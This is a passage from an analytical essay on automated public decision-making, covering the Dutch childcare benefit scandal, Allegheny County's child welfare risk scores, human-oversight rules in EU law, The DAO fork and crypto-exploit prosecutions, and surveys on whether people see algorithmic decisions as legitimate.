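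Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. The tax authority, which runs the benefit, took an all-or-nothing view of the law. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share, or who had made certain paperwork mistakes, had to repay the whole year's benefit.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents should pay €2,000. They can prove they paid only €11,500. On the all-or-nothing interpretation, they must repay the full €10,000 because they can't prove they paid the other €500. If the benefit were proportional to the proven costs, they would keep 11,500/12,000 of it, or about €9,583, and repay about €417.

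Families appealed, and many lost. The Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for most disputes with the Dutch government, held that the law gave the tax authority no power to award part of the benefit or to reduce the debt. On 23 October 2019 it reversed this position. It ruled that parents could keep a share of the benefit in proportion to the costs they had paid, and that the authority had to consider whether recovering the money would be disproportionate. Parliament hadn't amended the law first, so the all-or-nothing rule had been an interpretation, although the authority and the judges had treated it as required by law.

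In 2020, parliament changed the law so that officials could reduce disproportionately harsh recoveries and make exceptions in cases of hardship. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, criticized ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. The government resigned the following month. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, the Council of State's judicial division concluded that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long, and its chair apologized.

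Software played a part in the affair, which people often cite as a failure of algorithms. The tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check, and the model took into account whether applicants had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. But the all-or-nothing rule did not come from the model. Officials reviewed the files the model selected, and judges heard the appeals. The affair is therefore better evidence that people can apply a rule without judgment than that computers do.

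As in Australia, someone inside the government had objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her employer that it had acted unlawfully in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. The authority didn't follow her advice for years.

A defender of fixed rules such as Schauer could reply that the all-or-nothing rule was simply a bad one. The proportional calculation is just as mechanical, and it would have reduced the family's debt from €10,000 to €417 without any official's judgment. This reply works well for families who couldn't prove part of what they had paid, but less well for a mother whose childcare agency had falsified the records without her knowledge. A proportional rule would still charge her for the missing costs, so she would need the hardship provisions.

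The two scandals call for different remedies. A competent and honest check of whether the software complied with the law would have stopped Robodebt before it started. The Dutch demands would have passed the same check before October 2019, because the highest court had upheld the interpretation behind them. Stopping them required someone to ask whether the state should make a decision even if it was legally valid.

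### Screeners who questioned the score

Researchers can rarely tell which computer recommendations were wrong, so it is hard for them to measure how much good officials do by looking at individual cases. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave them a chance to do so. The county's child welfare hotline receives reports of possible child abuse or neglect, and its staff decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has helped them by giving most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If a child's estimated risk of removal from home is high enough, the program labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

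For some time, the program miscalculated part of the data used to produce the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the actions they had taken.

Staff used the program but didn't always follow it. They investigated 66% of all cases it labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those that got the label by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

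The later investigations suggest that they chose well. In that same score range, social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

These results have limits. The corrected score is a better prediction but can still be wrong about a child, and most of the displayed scores were close to it. Staff still investigated more than half of the cases wrongly labeled mandatory. Because De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past records, they couldn't vary the working conditions to find out what had helped.

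De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons why staff caught errors in the scores. Staff could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. New staff who have always had a score in front of them might not catch as many errors. The researchers wonder whether a score with an explanation would have made the fault easier to notice or discouraged staff from looking at the original records.

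Much of the staff's work was fact-finding. If a family's file shows three earlier reports but the program counted none, a screener can correct the score without considering what the county owes the child. But she also has to decide whether to investigate, and the score covers only one of the relevant considerations. So the study supports keeping people in the process, but it doesn't show how much of their success came from ethical judgment.

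### Why requiring a human often isn't enough

Many governments now require a person to oversee automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though the evidence suggests they usually can't. In his view, the policies also give agencies a false sense of security and let them and their suppliers avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms.

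Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review supports much of his pessimism. People given a computer's prediction often decide no better than people without one, and they tend to do worse than the prediction alone. Some follow the computer even when other information contradicts it. Researchers have seen this tendency, called automation bias, in airline cockpits and hospitals. Others stop trusting a program after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

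Officials can also be unfair when they depart from an automated system's advice. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black. In the earlier comparison of rules and discretion, x stands for this kind of error.

Allegheny County's staff did better, but they had time, separate information and experience. Dutch grants officials in the early 1980s pressed a button to accept each decision, though they also had the power to reject it. Both offices would satisfy a law that only requires a human to be present.

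Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using it at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to the public for democratic review and approval. Under this rule, the finding that 95% of averaged debts differed from the manual calculation should have come out before Robodebt began. But the proposal depends on honest disclosure, which Robodebt lacked. Requirements for human review are still popular. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes them as the default safeguard in recent American policy on government AI.

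### Human review in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still insist that a human intervene. A benefit agency would normally rely on the third exception, so a claimant's right to human intervention depends largely on the safeguards in the law that authorizes the system.

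In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to get around the word "solely" by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. Courts therefore have to consider how much influence a score has, as well as who formally makes the decision. The ruling doesn't specify how strong that influence must be. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is clearly covered, but Allegheny County's system would be harder to classify, because staff declined to investigate a third of the cases marked mandatory.

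Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems of this kind, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

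Even then, Article 14 may not apply to the simplest programs. The Act's preamble says that its definition of AI shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that divides a year's income by 26 and the one that compares the late wages with 1,000 would probably fall outside that definition. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to both, since it doesn't depend on whether the software counts as AI.

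### Automation that nobody investigates

Scandals alone can't be used to estimate how often automated systems go wrong. Robodebt had a royal commission because it harmed hundreds of thousands of people, while a system that pays the right amount on time rarely attracts an inquiry.

Politics also contributed to both disasters. The Royal Commission described Australian ministers on a "quest for savings" and public servants who went to great lengths to oblige them. Dutch politicians had demanded tougher checks after a 2013 scandal in which gangs brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits fraudulently. Governments with these aims might have treated claimants harshly with paper files too, as Dutch officials and judges largely did. In Australia, automation increased the scale of the harm, because staff investigating each debt by hand could never have sent 20,000 notices a week.

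Some systems seem to work well with very little discretion. Sweden pays most parents a child allowance automatically after a birth, without an application. The basic amount is the same for every child and doesn't depend on the parents' income, so nobody has to average wages or prove contributions. Most drivers pay Dutch speeding fines without appealing, but this is only weak evidence that the fines are fair, since a driver who thinks a fine is unjust may decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble.

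These systems need only a few facts, which are usually easy to check, and a mistake in one case seldom ruins anybody. Designers can sometimes give a more complicated benefit the same advantages. For example, since December 2020, Australia has used employers' payroll reports to help fill in the income that people on benefits declare. This reduces the need to guess what someone earned in a given fortnight, without giving officials more discretion.

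A system can also work well for routine payments and badly for detecting fraud. The agency that now runs Dutch student grants is a successor to the one that Bovens and Zouridis studied. In 2024 the Dutch government apologized because the agency's checks on students who claimed to live away from their parents had indirectly discriminated against those with a migration background. The agency had used an algorithm to help choose whom to check, but staff also selected students, and inspectors visited the students' homes.

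## Which automated outcomes people accept as legitimate

Opinion surveys and cases where people were free to reject a valid result are better evidence of what people consider legitimate than whether they paid. The Dutch drivers who paid their speeding fines and the Australians who repaid Robodebt debts didn't necessarily think a computer should be demanding the money.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, a shared ledger that stores programs as well as payments. Investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on how to use it. According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, about 11,000 investors contributed roughly $150 million, or 14% of all ether in existence.

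On 17 June 2016 someone began draining The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. Its contract let investors leave with their share, but it sent the money before reducing their balance. A program that received the money could request it again before the balance changed. If an investor was owed 100 ether and her program requested it 30 times, she would leave with 3,000. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, Ethereum's co-creator Vitalik Buterin (2016) told users the same day that an attacker was exploiting a "recursive calling vulnerability". The attacker took 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund, then worth some $53 million. Five days before the attack, one of The DAO's creators had written that this kind of bug didn't put the fund at risk (WithSecure, 2016).

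The contract's rules stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about whether to reverse the transfer. Some held that "code is law". The DAO's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it in English, so in their view the attacker had only used the fund as its rules allowed. Someone claiming to be the attacker made the same argument and, according to the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini, threatened to sue anyone who seized the ether. Opponents of a reversal also argued that people value a blockchain partly because nobody can take back a payment, and that users who reversed this one might later give in to a government that wanted to reverse others.

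Supporters of a reversal thought that the investors had plainly never agreed to let the attacker take their funds. They also had their own interests to protect, because the attacker held enough to destabilize Ethereum. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) puts Ethereum's whole market value at only about $1.5 billion at the time.

The supporters won on 20 July 2016, when a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's software that older versions would not accept, moved about 12 million ether into a new contract from which investors could reclaim their money. This was far more than the attacker had taken, because friendly hackers had used the same bug to rescue other ether from the fund. The attacker's withdrawals stayed on record, although Fortune (2016) described the fork as rewriting the ledger. The fork added one transfer that Ethereum's ordinary rules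 would have forbidden. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, called this an "irregular state change" and reported that roughly 85% of miners, who ran the computers that kept the ledger, were working on the new version.

A minority continued the old version as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether. Both ledgers ran correctly under their own rules but recorded different owners for the money.

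The people who organized Ethereum Classic had to use judgment too. The old software would run without anyone deliberating, but they had to decide that it should, knowing who would profit. "Code is law" is a principle about how much authority code ought to have, and it isn't itself in the code. Its supporters defended it with reasons, such as predictability, that Scalia would have recognized. They have since changed Ethereum Classic's software, for example to limit the supply of coins, so they also had to judge which changes were acceptable. Some miners may have stayed only because it paid, so mining the old chain doesn't by itself show that someone had thought about the ethics.

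The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* explains that the episode helped establish what Buterin calls Ethereum's "social layer", the people who set and defend the network's priorities. They haven't followed a fixed rule. In 2018, after a fault in another program, the Parity wallet, had frozen about 514,000 ether, they declined to restore it. Gnosis Chain, a smaller network, has since carried out its own hard fork to recover $9 million after a hack.

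The 85% figure is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks, because it describes miners, whose influence depended on their computing power. A poll weighted by how much ether people held also favored the fork by a wide margin, but the voters held only a small share of all ether.

### Trades that the code allowed

American prosecutors have since asked courts to treat similar exploits as crimes. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a platform whose software automatically lent cryptocurrency against collateral. He traded with himself to push up the price of the platform's token, then borrowed against holdings whose value had risen with it. He called this a legal trading strategy, but a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

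Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the verdict in May 2025. He set aside two convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, 2025, *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*). That ruling did not decide whether the conduct was lawful. On the third charge, wire fraud, he acquitted Eisenberg because the evidence showed no false statement. The platform had no terms of service, nothing showed that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay, and the software itself had measured the value of the collateral.

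WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that a platform's functions can help define what its users are entitled to expect, but this falls well short of "code is law". The court didn't think that what Mango's code permitted was relevant to Eisenberg's trades on other platforms, which it assessed by their effect on the wider market.

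Prosecutors have appealed Eisenberg's acquittal. In a December 2025 brief, described in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes repaying, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest. They also argued that people controlled the algorithm and could change or pause the platform, as they did in response to Eisenberg. No decision on the appeal has been found.

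The other case concerned Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who made about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds in April 2023. They targeted traders whose bots profit from the order in which Ethereum processes transactions. The brothers offered trades as bait and used an invalid signature to make a widely used program, MEV-Boost, reveal the bots' orders. Then they changed the bait from a purchase to a sale. Prosecutors called this deception. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, a defense lawyer pointed to Eisenberg's acquittal and replied that the bait trades came with no promise about the order of trades.

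Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial after the jury couldn't agree in three days. Jurors had told her that some of them had cried and many hadn't slept, according to DL News. On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying that the question was not whether their conduct was "right or moral", or even whether it broke laws they weren't charged under. She found no misrepresentation in the trades and noted that the brothers hadn't made them on a regulated market with rules against such conduct.

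Her acquittal is probably final, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury has deadlocked. Eisenberg's acquittal isn't final. Prosecutors could appeal it because a jury had convicted him, so a higher court could restore the verdict without a new trial.

In both cases the judge asked what the defendants had represented to other people, and treated the code as evidence on that question. Neither judge held that the traders were entitled to the money because the software had released it. Clarke had a good reason to keep her own moral view out of the decision, since people should know in advance what criminal law forbids, and nobody had prosecuted a scheme like this before. But because she kept it out, her decision to acquit can't count as approval of the scheme.

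### Ratings of invented decisions

Jurors and miners consider one case at a time, but respondents in a factorial vignette survey rate a series of short invented cases whose details vary at random. One case might describe an algorithm that wrongly rejects a loan application and allows no appeal, and another might describe the same error with a right of appeal. Because the details vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the ratings.

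Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, used this method to study decisions by firms. Notices and impact statements generally didn't make a decision seem more legitimate, but a good outcome did. The right to appeal made bad outcomes more acceptable. Neither a good outcome nor an appeal made up for using arbitrary or morally dubious factors, such as the day of the week or race. Danielle Johnson's universal credit depended partly on the day of the week, because she lost money when her payday fell on a weekend. However, the survey's respondents were rating companies, not a government.

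A companion study compared algorithms with people making similar public policy decisions. Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found that human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, especially important ones such as parole. Errors reduced perceived legitimacy more when people made them than when algorithms did. This may be because people don't suspect software of carelessness or spite.

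Courts are a harder test, because many people think that a day in court means being heard by another person. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments in which Americans judged the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Respondents thought the proceedings before a human judge were fairer. Holding a hearing and giving a decision that people could understand narrowed the gap, and an AI judge that did both seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. The human advantage came more from a belief that human judges were accurate and thorough than that they gave people a better chance to speak.

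The last finding suggests that the gap could shrink if people believed AI judges were accurate. But the comparison that favors AI depends on a poor human procedure, so it is weak evidence about replacing a court that already holds hearings and gives reasons. It is more relevant to a benefit office where officers decide from the file and send a form letter. There, the claimant with the late wages might prefer software that prompted her to explain what had happened.

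In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray report nine studies in which participants disliked letting machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. Participants objected even when the decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray tried three changes, including limiting the machine to giving advice. Some reduced the aversion, but none reliably removed it. The studies predate today's chatbots, so people's beliefs about machines' ability to think may have changed.

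*In AI We Trust?* (Araujo et al., 2020) surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands, who had mixed views about whether automated decisions were fair in general. When asked about specific decisions in health, justice and the media, they often rated the AI as highly as a human expert, or higher. This may be because a general question reminds people of scandals, while a specific one leads them to compare the software with the doctor or official who would otherwise decide.

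Acceptance also depends on the purpose of the decision. In *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, Raviv (2025) ran a series of experiments within a national US survey and found that people more readily accepted algorithms in decisions designed to assist. If that holds for benefits, claimants might welcome an agency's software when it pays them automatically but object when it takes money back.

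*Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a master's thesis, reports a Dutch experiment in which 164 people were asked about automated decisions in local government. The experiment varied how complex the task was and whether a person was involved. Consistent with much of the earlier work, participants considered automation less legitimate for complex tasks and when nobody oversaw it. With about 82 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.44 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss a modest effect.

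Who the human is may also matter. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) examined combinations of people and algorithms enforcing a policy. The decision-maker's profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest the decision-maker seemed, but the type of model and the source of its data did not.

### Acceptance and the right to decide

In many of these studies, people are more comfortable when a human is involved. This is useful to an agency that wants fewer complaints, but it may also tempt the agency to add a reviewer only for appearance. Green found that people usually can't oversee algorithms effectively, and survey respondents who read that "an official reviews each decision" can't know whether the official reads the files. An officer who approves hundreds of recoveries a day without reading them could therefore make the system more acceptable without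 making any claimant safer.

People can also accept a wrong more easily because a machine commits it. Bigman, Gray and colleagues reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023) that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible. The women lose the same jobs in both cases, so people's greater acceptance of the algorithm's decision does not make it more justified.

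Researchers who survey people about a decision usually take for granted that somebody is entitled to make it. A respondent who rates an agency's fraud model six out of seven for legitimacy may never have considered whether the agency should score people at all. Martin and Waldman treat the legitimacy of a decision and the legitimacy of the firm as separate things to measure. Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar complaint about researchers on fair algorithms, who propose statistical tests for whether a power is used fairly without asking whether anyone should have it. They note that feminist and Afro-feminist scholars have gone further and called for abolishing some automated systems.

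Widespread rejection is more informative than acceptance. If claimants keep objecting that software counts their late wages in the wrong month, they may have noticed something its designers missed, and officials have a reason to investigate even if the courts have upheld the rule. Acceptance also matters to people who think authority needs consent, but only if it comes from those the system governs, and they know how it works and can refuse. Survey respondents reading about an imaginary parole board don't meet those conditions.

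Ethereum's users had more choice about which rules to accept than a claimant subject to an agency's software, who has no other agency to go to. Anyone who held ether outside The DAO before the fork had the same amount on both ledgers afterward, so a user who rejected the majority's decision could carry on under the old rules.
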